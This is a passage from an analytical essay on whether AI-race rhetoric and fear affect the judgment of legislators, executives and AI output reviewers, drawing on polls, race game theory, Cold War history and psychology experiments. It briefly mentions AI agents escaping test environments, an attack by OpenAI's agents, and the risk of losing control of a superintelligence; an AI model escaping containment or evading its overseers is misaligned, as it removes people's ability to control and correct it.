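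Polls that ask people to choose between leadership and safety come closer to the decision legislators face. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026), a report from the polling company Change Research, covers a survey of 2,702 registered voters from April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if this might mean giving up the country's lead to China. Republicans were less keen than others, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. In an earlier survey of 2,299 voters, from March 2025, a majority also preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive, though most still wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

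These answers depend on how voters imagine the trade-off. They accepted a possible loss of the lead, which is easier than accepting a definite one. "Stricter rules" could also mean anything from a label on AI-generated pictures to a ban on training large models. A voter who chose safety in the poll might change her mind if a legislator told her a particular rule would put American companies a year behind.

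Other polls also find that safety is popular, though some are less useful than others. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports on a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants protection from AI and so had an interest in the result. The headline also compares the popularity of two separate ideas, which doesn't tell us what people would choose if they could have only one.

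*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested preferences more carefully with a conjoint experiment in seven countries. Conjoint experiments randomly vary several features of a policy at once to measure how much each one affects people's choices. On average, people preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, and preferred international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules is hard to reconcile with the idea that people everywhere now see AI mainly as a contest between nations.

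These results make it unlikely that talk of an AI race has persuaded most Americans to see safety rules as surrender. It may still have reduced their support for those rules, since no poll can show what people would think if they had never heard AI described as a race. It may also have more influence on the officials and executives who repeat it to one another, and a few hundred people in Washington could block a rule that most voters want.

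### From race talk to fear to judgment

None of these studies tests the whole causal chain, in which race talk causes fear and fear worsens judgment. Zhang and Dafoe measured opinions, and Schiff and Schiff measured attention. Horowitz came closest to showing that a rival makes people accept more dangerous technology, but the information used in that study might change a calm person's mind too. The polls didn't compare different descriptions of the same facts. None of the experiments both measured fear and scored people's decisions against a standard of good judgment.

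Even if calling AI an arms race strongly affected policy, that would not be enough to show that psychological security improves oversight. People might respond out of loyalty to their own side, because they learned something new about a rival, or because the phrase gave them an excuse to do what they already wanted. Reassuring them would do little in any of these cases.

A better experiment would give legislators or their staff one of three briefings on AI that differ in only one paragraph. The first would describe Chinese progress in neutral terms, and the second would describe the same progress as an arms race that the country is losing. The third would use the race language but add that the country has good defences and time to respond. Everyone would report how threatened they felt, then decide on ten proposed safety rules that reduce risk equally, five of which would take a developer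 an afternoon to follow and five of which would take six months.

Suppose a legislator who reads the neutral version supports four of the quick rules and two of the slow ones. If the race version leads her to support four quick rules and no slow ones, she is putting more weight on speed, which may be reasonable. If it leads her to support two of each, she has stopped distinguishing quick rules from slow ones, and her judgment has become worse. A poll that counted only how many rules she supported would not show the difference, because the total is four either way. If fear worsened her judgment, the third version should reduce both the fear and the mistakes.

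## Would calm rivals race anyway?

Executives might cut safety tests short to launch before a rival whether they are frightened or calm. Reassurance might help the frightened ones, but the calm ones would need different incentives, such as a rule that also binds the rival. The company cases and framing experiments described earlier cannot separate the effects of fear from those of incentives. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, can at least show whether rivals would race if they had no feelings.

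### A race without feelings

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal article 2016) models such a race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

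Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is that team's enmity towards the others. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

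*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If the answer is above 1, the teams take full precautions. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1, safety settles at 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%, even though nobody in the model is anxious or confused.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

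| Teams | *e* | μ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. A larger μ makes it less likely, because skill then counts for more and a team gains less by skipping precautions. Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how strong they are relative to their competitors. A team that learns it is weak has to take risks to win, and so does a leading team that learns a competitor is close behind. But a leading team that learns it is far ahead can be careful and still win.

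Psychology could matter in this model through its effect on enmity. A team's enmity may come from dislike of its rival or from a careful judgment that the rival would misuse a powerful AI. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Calming executives would help only if it also made them mind losing less.

The model simplifies a lot. It assumes that teams choose their safety level once, that every precaution slows them down, and that no regulator can punish a reckless team. It proves that calm rivals could race, but it can't be used to estimate how much of the racing between real companies has the same cause.

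### When beliefs about a rival matter

A simpler game shows when fear of a rival could change a decision. Two companies each choose to be careful or to rush. Winning is worth 100, and a disaster costs each company *D*, whichever of them causes it. A company's expected payoff is:

100 × chance of winning − *D* × chance of disaster

| Company, rival | Chance of winning | Chance of disaster | Payoff, *D* = 200 | Payoff, *D* = 350 |
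|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, careful | 50% | 2% | 46 | 43 |
| Rushes, careful | 80% | 12% | 56 | 38 |
| Careful, rushes | 20% | 12% | −4 | −22 |
| Rushes, rushes | 50% | 20% | 10 | −20 |

If *D* is 200, a company does better by rushing whatever its rival does. It earns 56 instead of 46 against a careful rival, and 10 instead of −4 against one that rushes. Both companies therefore rush and get 10 each, though they would have got 46 each if both had been careful. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and being calm doesn't change either company's best choice. A fine worth 15 for rushing would make care the better choice in both cases.

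If *D* is 350, the best choice depends on the rival. Care is better against a careful rival (43 against 38), but rushing is slightly better against one that rushes (−20 against −22). Let *p* be the chance, in the company's opinion, that its rival will rush. The two choices are then worth:

careful: 43(1 − *p*) − 22*p* = 43 − 65*p*

rush: 38(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 38 − 58*p*

Rushing is better if *p* is above 5/7, or about 0.71. A company that puts *p* at 0.5 will be careful, since care is worth 10.5 and rushing 9. If fear raises its estimate to 0.8, it will rush, since care is then worth −9 and rushing −8.4.

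If the rival was going to be careful, the frightened company loses only 5 points by making this mistake, but its rival loses 65. If both companies make it, each ends up with −20 instead of 43, and each will take the other's haste as proof that it was right to worry. But raising the estimate is a mistake only if the evidence doesn't support it. A company that learns its rival has cancelled its safety tests should raise *p*, however calm its executives are.

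Beliefs about the rival matter only when *D* is between 300 and 375. Below that range, rushing is better whatever the rival does, and above it, care is. Because the numbers are invented, the width of the range isn't evidence about real companies. But the example does show that two fears can have opposite effects. Fear that a rival will rush raises *p* and favours rushing, while fear of what AI might do raises the perceived *D* and favours care.

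### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) used the same two kinds of game to explain why countries that want peace may still arm against each other. The second kind is the Stag Hunt, named after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, and each would rather have stag than rabbit. But a hunter who suspects that another will leave to chase a rabbit may leave first.

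The security dilemma is that many of the things a country does to protect itself make other countries less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German trade and colonies. Germany had reason to worry whatever the British intended, even if the two countries had understood each other perfectly.

Misunderstanding can make a race worse. As Jervis points out, leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. They may not see that their own weapons frighten others, or that others are arming out of fear. When the Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear it. Anyone who believed this would take a Soviet objection as a sign that the Soviet Union was planning aggression.

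Countries that could survive being cheated can wait to see what a rival does. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country had a wide enough margin of safety to let the Soviet Union take the lead for a while. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". The two sides disagreed about how much loss the country could withstand, which is close to a disagreement about how secure it should feel.

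This partly supports the idea that security improves judgment, but a leader who feels too secure may miss a real aggressor. Jervis describes how British leaders in the 1930s tried to satisfy Hitler because they mistakenly believed his grievances were limited and legitimate.

Jervis thought the security dilemma is more severe in some situations than in others. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face it and that it almost always makes them compete. If Rosato is right, calmer leaders in Washington and Beijing would still compete, though perhaps more sensibly.

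### The missile gap

A clear case of a country misjudging its rival began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or in 1962 at the latest. The United States had none in service, and many politicians, including John F. Kennedy, accused President Eisenhower of letting a "missile gap" open.

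The missile gap favoured the United States. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number of operational launchers is usually put at about four. By then the United States had dozens of intercontinental missiles, as well as missile submarines and a far larger bomber force.

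Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed and resisted the largest programmes his advisers proposed. He still sped up work on missiles and agreed to place medium-range ones in Britain, Italy and Turkey. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap. The next month, Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress for more missile submarines and double the capacity to build Minuteman missiles. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen.

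This fits the game with *D* = 350, in which a country rushes because it overestimates its rival. McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have built so many missiles if it had known more about Soviet plans. The build-up probably also increased Soviet fears. Historians often cite the missile imbalance as one of Nikita Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

But fear only partly explains the overestimate. The 1958 figures described what the Soviet Union could build, and the agencies had little evidence of what it was building. Khrushchev also boasted about his missiles, so even a calm analyst might have overestimated them. Better photographs corrected the estimate, and there is no sign that anyone had to be reassured first.

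The mistaken belief also doesn't explain the whole buildup, because most of the Minutemen entered service after the agencies had cut their estimate. Kennedy had promised voters a stronger defence and the Air Force wanted more missiles, and those incentives remained after the estimate was corrected.

### Wanting to beat one rival

People may also race because competing excites them. The psychologists Gillian Ku, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan call this *competitive arousal*, a heated state in which people want to win almost regardless of the consequences. In their 2005 experiment, which Scientific American's *Meeting Your Match* describes, people imagined bidding for a unique item after deciding to pay no more than $150. In the final round, some learned that eight competitors remained, and others that only one did. All of them then had to decide whether to bid higher after learning that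 a competitor had bid $150.

When bidding with imaginary money, people with one competitor said they felt much more excited and anxious than people with eight, and they were far more likely to exceed their limit. Scientific American calls this irrational, because an item that eight other people still want is probably worth more. But the difference could be strategic rather than emotional, since one more bid may well defeat a single competitor but is unlikely to defeat eight.

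A real auction gives a better idea of where calculation stops and excitement takes over. *Auctions and Auction Fever* (Ku, 2000) describes a class of business students who bid for a $20 note in an auction where the second-highest bidder also had to pay but got nothing. Two students kept bidding past $20, and the winner paid $2,000.

The early bids made some sense. A student who has bid $19 and faces a rival bid of $20 will lose $19 if she stops, but only $1 if she bids $21 and wins. By the time bids reached $1,200, they were rising by $50 each time. A student then had to add $100 to her own last bid for a chance to win $20, so each new bid left her worse off even if it ended the auction. Money can't explain those later bids, and the winner said that "my ego took over".

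*Auction Fever* (Adam, Ku and Lux, 2019) reports that excitement from an unrelated source can also raise bids. Some participants spent ten minutes on a hard matching task with a tight time limit, lively music and prizes that depended on beating others. The rest did an easier version to soothing music. All then made secret bids on jars of coins worth €2.37 and €11.85. The 118 people with usable heart recordings showed the expected difference in arousal, and those in the first group bid about half a standard deviation more.

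This is better evidence that arousal changes bids, because the two groups faced the same auctions. However, the soothing music may have lowered one group's bids as much as the hard task raised the other's. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that some economists doubt auction fever exists.

Competition doesn't always make people reckless, either. In *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson randomly assigned 115 people to compete or not while playing a card game that measures risk-taking. The competitors were more aroused but did not take more risks on average.

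If competitive arousal affects AI companies, it would probably do so around a launch. A 2008 article by Malhotra, Ku and Murnighan, summarised in CBS News' *When Winning Is Everything*, lists three causes: intense rivalry (especially with few competitors), time pressure and an audience. A release committee facing one rival's launch date and a crowd of journalists has all three. The article advises companies buying another firm to set their highest price before the news gets out. Similarly, before a committee knows when its rival will launch, it could decide which test results would stop a release.

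Calming rivals would not necessarily make them feel more secure, because arousal includes excitement as well as fear. A confident team that expects to win may want victory as much as a frightened one does.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In the game with *D* = 350, a calm American government would want to know how likely China is to rush. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to build superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people. They warn that the United States could provoke a race by behaving as if one had begun. It might then lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI it had built.

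They give reasons for doubting that the race has started. Neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy and technology controls used in the nuclear arms race. In public, at least, China doesn't talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

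The lack of secrecy is useful evidence because a large secret project would probably leave traces, such as leading researchers no longer publishing. Public statements are weaker evidence because a government that was racing might not say so. The chip sales show only that the United States has been inconsistent.

However, China is clearly competing in AI, as its 2030 goal and the shrinking performance gap show. Werner (2024, *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*) reported that China had responded to American chip controls by restricting exports of the metals gallium and germanium and creating a $47.5 billion chip fund. This doesn't necessarily mean China is aiming for superintelligence, but the same chips and engineers would be useful if it later decided to. A country close behind the leader can wait and rush later, so American officials also have to guess what China would do if superintelligence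 seemed near.

Some people who think the race is real or unavoidable also care about safety. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard because a healthy lead would let it slow down at the critical moment and make its AI safe. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this, because a team that knows it is far ahead takes more precautions. But teams in the model don't have to earn their lead, and a real country might cut back on safety to get one.

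Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed China would not attack before the United States finished, and that Washington would spend its lead on safety. They doubt the second assumption because the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. A president who promised to slow down at a certain point would make Aschenbrenner's plan more credible, but rivals would still have to believe the promise.

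Both sides could be right about China today and still disagree about what to do. If a disaster would be bad enough, the United States should be careful even if China rushes. Rendall and colleagues lean this way because they think losing control of AI could end in human extinction. Others may think Chinese dominance would be nearly as bad. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that this view, which resembles the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", could lead officials to accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control.

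Race talk may also change China's choice. Werner calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which each side's efforts to protect itself confirm the other's suspicions. Xiao, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that race talk leads officials to mistake precautions for hostile moves, and that they might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for an attack. Werner and Xiao describe how this security dilemma might work between the two countries, but neither measures whether it is happening. Xiao recommends small steps, such as technical exchanges on safety testing and a way to communicate during AI incidents.

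If each country would be careful as long as it expected the other to be, inspections could be enough to keep both careful. Jervis thought inspections could relieve immediate worries and warn of later dangers. If each country would rush whatever the other did, penalties would also be needed. A government may not accept the monitoring needed in either case.

Rendall and colleagues favour sharing safety research, since no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would help countries that are already rushing. In the game with *D* = 350, methods that halved every risk of disaster would raise their payoffs from −20 to 15. But the same methods could tempt careful countries to rush, because a lone rusher would then get 59 while two careful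 countries got 46.5 each. If both rushed, the chance of disaster would rise from 2% to 10%, even though their methods would be safer than before.

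## When does fear improve oversight?

In the game between two companies, fear of a disaster was a reason to be careful. Fear could also help individual overseers, because a reviewer who expects every output to be sound has little reason to look closely at any of them. If feeling secure makes people stop checking outputs, reassuring overseers would make oversight worse.

### Machines that usually work

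People often become complacent about a machine that has been reliable. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated this in 1993 with a flight simulation. Participants steered the aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges and fixed faults. Sometimes the system missed a fault, and the participants had to catch it. Participants whose system was equally reliable throughout caught about a third of the missed faults, while those whose system alternated between more and less reliable periods caught about four-fifths. When participants only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly all of them.

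A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not eliminate it. It appeared mainly when other tasks competed for people's attention. A reviewer is in that position when their AI tool is nearly always right and fifty more outputs are waiting. But fear may not be the remedy. The participants who did well had a less predictable machine than the others, but no more reason to be afraid. A manager could try to get the same result by adding known bad outputs to the queue, much as some airports add pictures of fake weapons to X-ray images of bags.

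The psychologist James Reason recommended "chronic unease", the wariness of people who don't take a quiet year as proof that their plant is safe. In 2014, Laura Fruhen, Rhona Flin and Robert McLeod divided it into five traits of managers: pessimism, a tendency to worry, vigilance, flexible thinking and the ability to imagine what could go wrong. Only the tendency to worry is much like fear. The idea comes mostly from accident investigations and managers' experience, not experiments, so it is unclear whether worry makes a plant safer or whether vigilance and imagination, which a manager could have while feeling secure, would be enough.

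### Smoke, viruses and lies

The psychologist Tsachi Ein-Dor argues that some insecure people protect everyone around them. His experiments concern attachment anxiety, a lasting worry that other people will reject or abandon you. *Facing danger* (Ein-Dor, 2014) describes an experiment in which groups of three sat in a room that slowly filled with harmless smoke, apparently from a broken computer. Groups noticed the smoke 11.5 seconds sooner for each extra point on the anxiety scale. The most anxious member of a group also detected it more often than expected by chance.

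Ein-Dor and Orgad Tal then tested whether anxious people pass on a warning. They led 80 undergraduates to believe that a virus was wiping a computer, and sent them for help (Jarrett, 2012, *The advantage of having an anxiously attached person on your team*). On the way, the students met someone with a survey to fill in, a manager who wanted photocopying done, a sign with instructions to wait, and a student who dropped a pile of papers. The more anxiously attached the students were, the less they let these things delay them. Neuroticism, a general tendency towards negative emotions, made no such difference, so the result may not apply to anxious people in general.

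Feeling secure may also make people slower to react to danger. The psychologist Jonathan Sime studied a fire at a resort on the Isle of Man in 1973. People who were near family members tended to ignore early noises and shouts, and reacted only when they saw smoke, flames or people running with fire extinguishers. Ein-Dor thinks secure people behave like this, though the families may simply have copied one another's calm.

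All the groups in the smoke experiment faced real smoke, and all the students had apparently set off a virus, so someone who raises the alarm about everything would have done just as well. To find out whether anxious people can tell danger from safety, researchers have to include cases where nothing is wrong, as experiments on lying do. *Anxious to Detect Deceit?* (Lozano, 2021) reviews several of these experiments and adds a larger one. Ein-Dor and others ran the first three in the table, and Wu and others ran the fourth.

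| Task | People | Result for anxiously attached people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven videos of true and false stories | 202 | Spotted more lies, but no more truths |
| Ten videos without obvious clues | 58 | Spotted more lies, but no more truths, and no faster |
| A card game with bluffing | 68 | Caught more cheats, even after subtracting false accusations |
| Ten recordings about travel | 173 | Less accurate when their pay depended on accuracy |
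| Twenty videos (Lozano) | 254 | Called more stories lies, whether true or false |

In Lozano's experiment, people with high attachment anxiety wrongly called 65% of the true stories lies, compared with 59% for people with low anxiety. They were no better at telling lies from truths, so anxiety was associated only with a greater readiness to call a story a lie. But participants judged only about half of her videos correctly, which is no better than guessing, so the videos were a poor test of whether anxious people are better at detecting lies.

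A more active task gave a result closer to Ein-Dor's. PsyPost's *Study finds anxious people make accurate shooting decisions* describes an experiment in which people were told to shoot at actors carrying guns but not at those carrying other objects. Participants who were high in attachment anxiety and comfortable with closeness hit more armed actors and took fewer shots at unarmed ones. If that result holds up, some anxious people detect danger more accurately, at least when it is visible.

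Lozano points out that if lies are rare, people will also stop listening to someone who keeps raising false alarms about them. Ein-Dor thinks groups that mix anxious and secure people cope best, because the anxious members notice a threat early and the secure ones organise the response. A release committee might therefore want one anxious member, provided her colleagues keep investigating her warnings.

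However, these experiments compared people who had worried about their relationships for years with people who hadn't, rather than making anyone anxious. They might help a company choose committee members, but they don't show that frightening the existing members would make them more watchful.

### Anxious citizens

Political scientists have studied whether anxiety makes people learn. *The Associations Between Discrete Emotions and Political Learning* (Graf, Donath and colleagues, 2024) explains affective intelligence theory, which George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen proposed in 2000. The theory describes two emotional systems. The disposition system supports habits, such as voting with one's party. The surveillance system responds to threats with anxiety, which interrupts those habits and makes people look for new information. If a legislator who normally opposes regulation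 became worried about AI, she might read the safety evidence before voting.

If the theory is right, a little anxiety would be good for AI policy. Graf and colleagues tested the theory by pooling 66 publications with more than 100,000 participants. Their measures of learning included following the news, discussing politics, searching for information and gaining knowledge.

| Emotion | Correlation with learning, surveys | Correlation with learning, experiments |
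|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.07) | 0.06 (−0.04 to 0.15) |
| Anger | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.12) | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.19) |

The correlations for anxiety are too small to distinguish from zero and slightly weaker than those for anger, even though the theory gives anxiety the main role. Small experiments usually exaggerate an effect, but the small experiments on anxiety found a weaker effect than the large ones. Adjusting for this raises the experimental estimate to about 0.18, which would still be a weak relationship, and the adjustment rests on only 14 datasets.

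How researchers measure learning also matters. Funck and Lau, in *A Meta‐Analytic Assessment of the Effects of Emotions on Political Information Search*, found that anxious people reported searching for more information, but found no link between anxiety and searching when researchers observed the search directly. They also found little reliable evidence that emotions change how much voters rely on mental shortcuts. Anxious people may overestimate how hard they are looking, so a manager who asks worried reviewers whether they are being thorough could get the wrong answer.

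Researchers also disagree about cause and effect. Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz argued in 2008 that emotions about politics may be rationalisations. For example, people may say a candidate makes them anxious because they already dislike him. Brader (2011), in *The Political Relevance of Emotions*, replied that they had taken too narrow a view of both the theory and the evidence. Experiments that make people anxious avoid part of the problem, but the average effect they find is uncertain.

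Even if anxious people search more, they may not search evenly. In *Anxious Politics* (2015), Albertson and Gadarian studied anxiety about public health, immigration, terrorism and climate change, and found that it prompts people to learn but draws them towards threatening information. In one experiment, participants who had been thinking about their worries over immigration browsed a mock news site, and they read, remembered and agreed with the threatening stories more. Gadarian and Albertson (2016) explained in a blog post about the book that people look for information partly to calm themselves, but tend to end up more alert to threats.

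This bias would do less harm to a reviewer than to a legislator. A reviewer looks for what is wrong with an output, so noticing the alarming sentence first may help her. A legislator has to judge how common a danger is and whether a rule would reduce it. If she reads ten reports of AI agents escaping their test environments and none about the safeguards that worked, she will know more about AI but still misjudge the risk. Albertson and Gadarian also warn that anxiety can push people to trust the government in a crisis, which leaves them open to manipulation.

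### Fear and anger

A threat can make people angry as well as afraid, and the two emotions may affect judgment differently. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, reported that fearful people made pessimistic estimates and cautious choices, while angry people were optimistic and took risks. They attributed this to the sense of uncertainty and lack of control that comes with fear, and the sense of certainty and control that comes with anger. If so, an executive who fears what a model might do would hold it back, while one who is furious that a rival has copied it might launch it.

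*Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) is a registered report that repeated three of the four original studies with 780 Americans. Participants answered questions about how fearful and angry they generally were. They then chose between a programme that would definitely save some people in a pandemic and a gamble that might save everyone or no one, and estimated their chances of events such as having a heart attack or winning an award.

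Angrier people were more willing to gamble, as predicted, but fearful people were no more cautious than others, though they were more pessimistic about the future (a correlation of −0.39). On its own, anger also went with slight pessimism (−0.15), and it predicted optimism only after Lu and colleagues adjusted for fear and happiness. Angry people tend to be fearful too (a correlation of 0.54), so the optimistic, angry person in the theory is someone angrier than her fear would suggest, and many angry executives will not fit that description.

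The replication left out the original experiment in which researchers induced fear or anger, so it can't show that either emotion causes anything. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022) pooled 28 experiments that induced emotions unrelated to the decision, and found that the results partly fitted the theory. Together, these studies provide moderate evidence that fear and anger differ, and weak evidence that fear makes people choose more carefully.

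Researchers who study threat should measure both fear and anger. A speech about a rival that cheats might frighten some committee members and infuriate others, and averaging their responses could hide two opposite effects. Pessimism improves a forecast if people would otherwise underestimate the danger, but makes it worse if they already overestimate it.

### The source of the stress

Overseers depend on other people to tell them about problems, so it matters how people treat one another under pressure. In *Tend-and-befriend toward peers, fight-or-flight toward stressors* (2026), Oswald, Dvorak and colleagues gave 121 young adults a group version of the Trier test, in front of unsmiling judges. The participants then played four-round games for real money, first with peers who had not taken the test and then with the judges. In each round, they could be generous or selfish.

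| Choice (average out of 4) | With a peer | With a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the other person with money | 2.52 | 2.02 |
| Repaid the other person's trust | 3.06 | 2.40 |
| Shared money | 2.83 | 2.27 |
| Punished an unfair offer | 0.54 | 0.74 |

If overseers behave similarly, a reviewer under pressure might cooperate with her teammates but withhold help from whoever is pressuring her. That would be a problem if the pressure came from an outside auditor who needed her to be frank.

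But the experiment doesn't show that stress caused the difference. No unstressed group played the games, and calm people might also be less generous to cold strangers in white coats. Participants with stronger physical reactions to the test did not show a larger difference in how they treated the two kinds of partner. Everyone played with peers first, so the difference may partly reflect people becoming less generous as the games went on. Oswald and colleagues acknowledge these problems and suggest adding an unstressed group and a friendly panel.

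*Anticipatory Threat Mitigates the Breakdown of Group Cooperation* did include a comparison without threat. In this experiment, 105 people in groups of three decided how much money to put into a common pot. Fewer of them left the contributions to others when they were at risk of electric shocks. A shared danger from outside may therefore help a team cooperate, but telling colleagues that a model they favour is unsafe is harder than putting money in a pot.

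### Frightening news about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common criticism that warnings about human extinction distract people from the harm AI does now. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about either catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated various outcomes on measures such as how likely AI was to cause them.

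The catastrophic headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people thought more likely than a catastrophe throughout. The second experiment came closest to showing a distraction effect, as people who read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference was just short of significance after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051), and there was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 people.

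These experiments are good evidence that people can worry about two things at once. They are weaker evidence about whether worry about one danger distracts a safety team from others, because survey respondents can rate every danger highly, while a team with 40 hours has to take time from one danger to study another. The experiments also don't show whether the headlines improved anyone's judgment, since a higher rating for catastrophic risk could be more or less accurate.

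Some campaigners doubt that extinction is the best subject for a warning. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not led to lasting public action, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for organisations that run or advise campaigns, so they judge a message by whether it mobilises people, which it can do without helping them understand the risk.

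People who see AI as dangerous favour safer rules. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the seven-country experiment described earlier, the 14,239 participants were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a rule if it put safety ahead of innovation. This preference was stronger among people who thought AI risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally. It was weaker among people with high incomes, university-level education and professional jobs, the group from which most legislators and executives come.

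The link between perceived risk and a preference for safety is a correlation, because the researchers randomly varied the rules but not how dangerous people thought AI was. People who already favour regulation may describe AI as riskier to justify their view. Knowledge could also play a part, since people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation in general. People can also perceive a risk without being frightened by it, as when an engineer calmly lists the ways a bridge could fail.

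People can also support regulation without being good at oversight. The participants chose between rules meant to promote safety and rules meant to promote innovation, but no one tested whether they could tell effective rules from ineffective ones. A frightened legislator might vote for every safety bill, including one that makes developers file reports that no one reviews.

### When fear is likely to help

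Fear seems most likely to help when it is about the task itself. People who feared smoke or viruses were afraid of the danger they had to deal with, so paying attention to their fear meant paying attention to the problem. By this standard, a reviewer's worry about a poison recipe is more likely to help than her worry about layoffs. But fear about the task doesn't always help. In the virtual-world experiments, people made worse decisions even though the threat came from the decision itself.

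An alarmed reviewer also needs time. Anxious readers understood as much as calm ones as long as they could reread the text or murmur it to themselves. If the reviewer has only two minutes left, she may know that something is wrong but be unable to find it. OpenAI's pauses after its agents' attack gave its staff time to investigate.

Frightening messages also work better when they tell people what they can do about the danger. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled experiments on such messages, mostly about health, with about 27,000 participants. The messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by a modest amount on average (d = 0.29), and by more when they included this advice. They generally worked even without it, which counts against the prediction that legislators who feel powerless will ignore a warning. But an overseer has to judge whether a warning is true, while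 a message about sunscreen only has to get people to act on it.

The usual advice that fear should be moderate has the least support. None of these experiments compared several levels of fear in people checking AI outputs, so nobody knows how much is too much. Research on working memory gives some reason to keep fear low when the task is complicated.

A company can create the better-supported conditions without frightening anyone. It can tell reviewers plainly what a harmful output could do, let them hold an output back while they check it, and name a person who must respond when they raise an alarm. If a reviewer also fears losing her job over a false alarm, she has a reason to keep quiet about a harmful output, and the company should remove that fear first.

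## Does making people feel more secure improve their judgment?

A company could change a reviewer's situation by no longer punishing false alarms, try to change only how she feels, perhaps with a short writing exercise before her shift, or teach her to work well while she is afraid. Researchers have tested all three approaches, mostly on people who have nothing to do with AI. Many studies measured feelings or attitudes rather than judgment, so a successful result doesn't always support the claim that security improves oversight.

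### Reminders of being loved

*Mental representations of attachment security* (Mikulincer, 2005) argues that people who feel loved and accepted have less need to defend their self-image and can put that effort into other things. It cites a study of students who had failed an exam. Those who tended to keep their distance from others were more likely than secure students to blame someone else or dismiss the exam as a poor test. A reviewer who reacted this way after missing an error would learn little from it.

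Psychologists can prime people to feel secure for a few minutes. According to *Enhancing the “Broaden and Build” Cycle of Attachment Security in Adulthood*, a 2020 review, some experimenters show people a Picasso drawing of a mother cradling her baby, or words such as "hug" and "safe". Others ask people to picture the face of someone who supports them.

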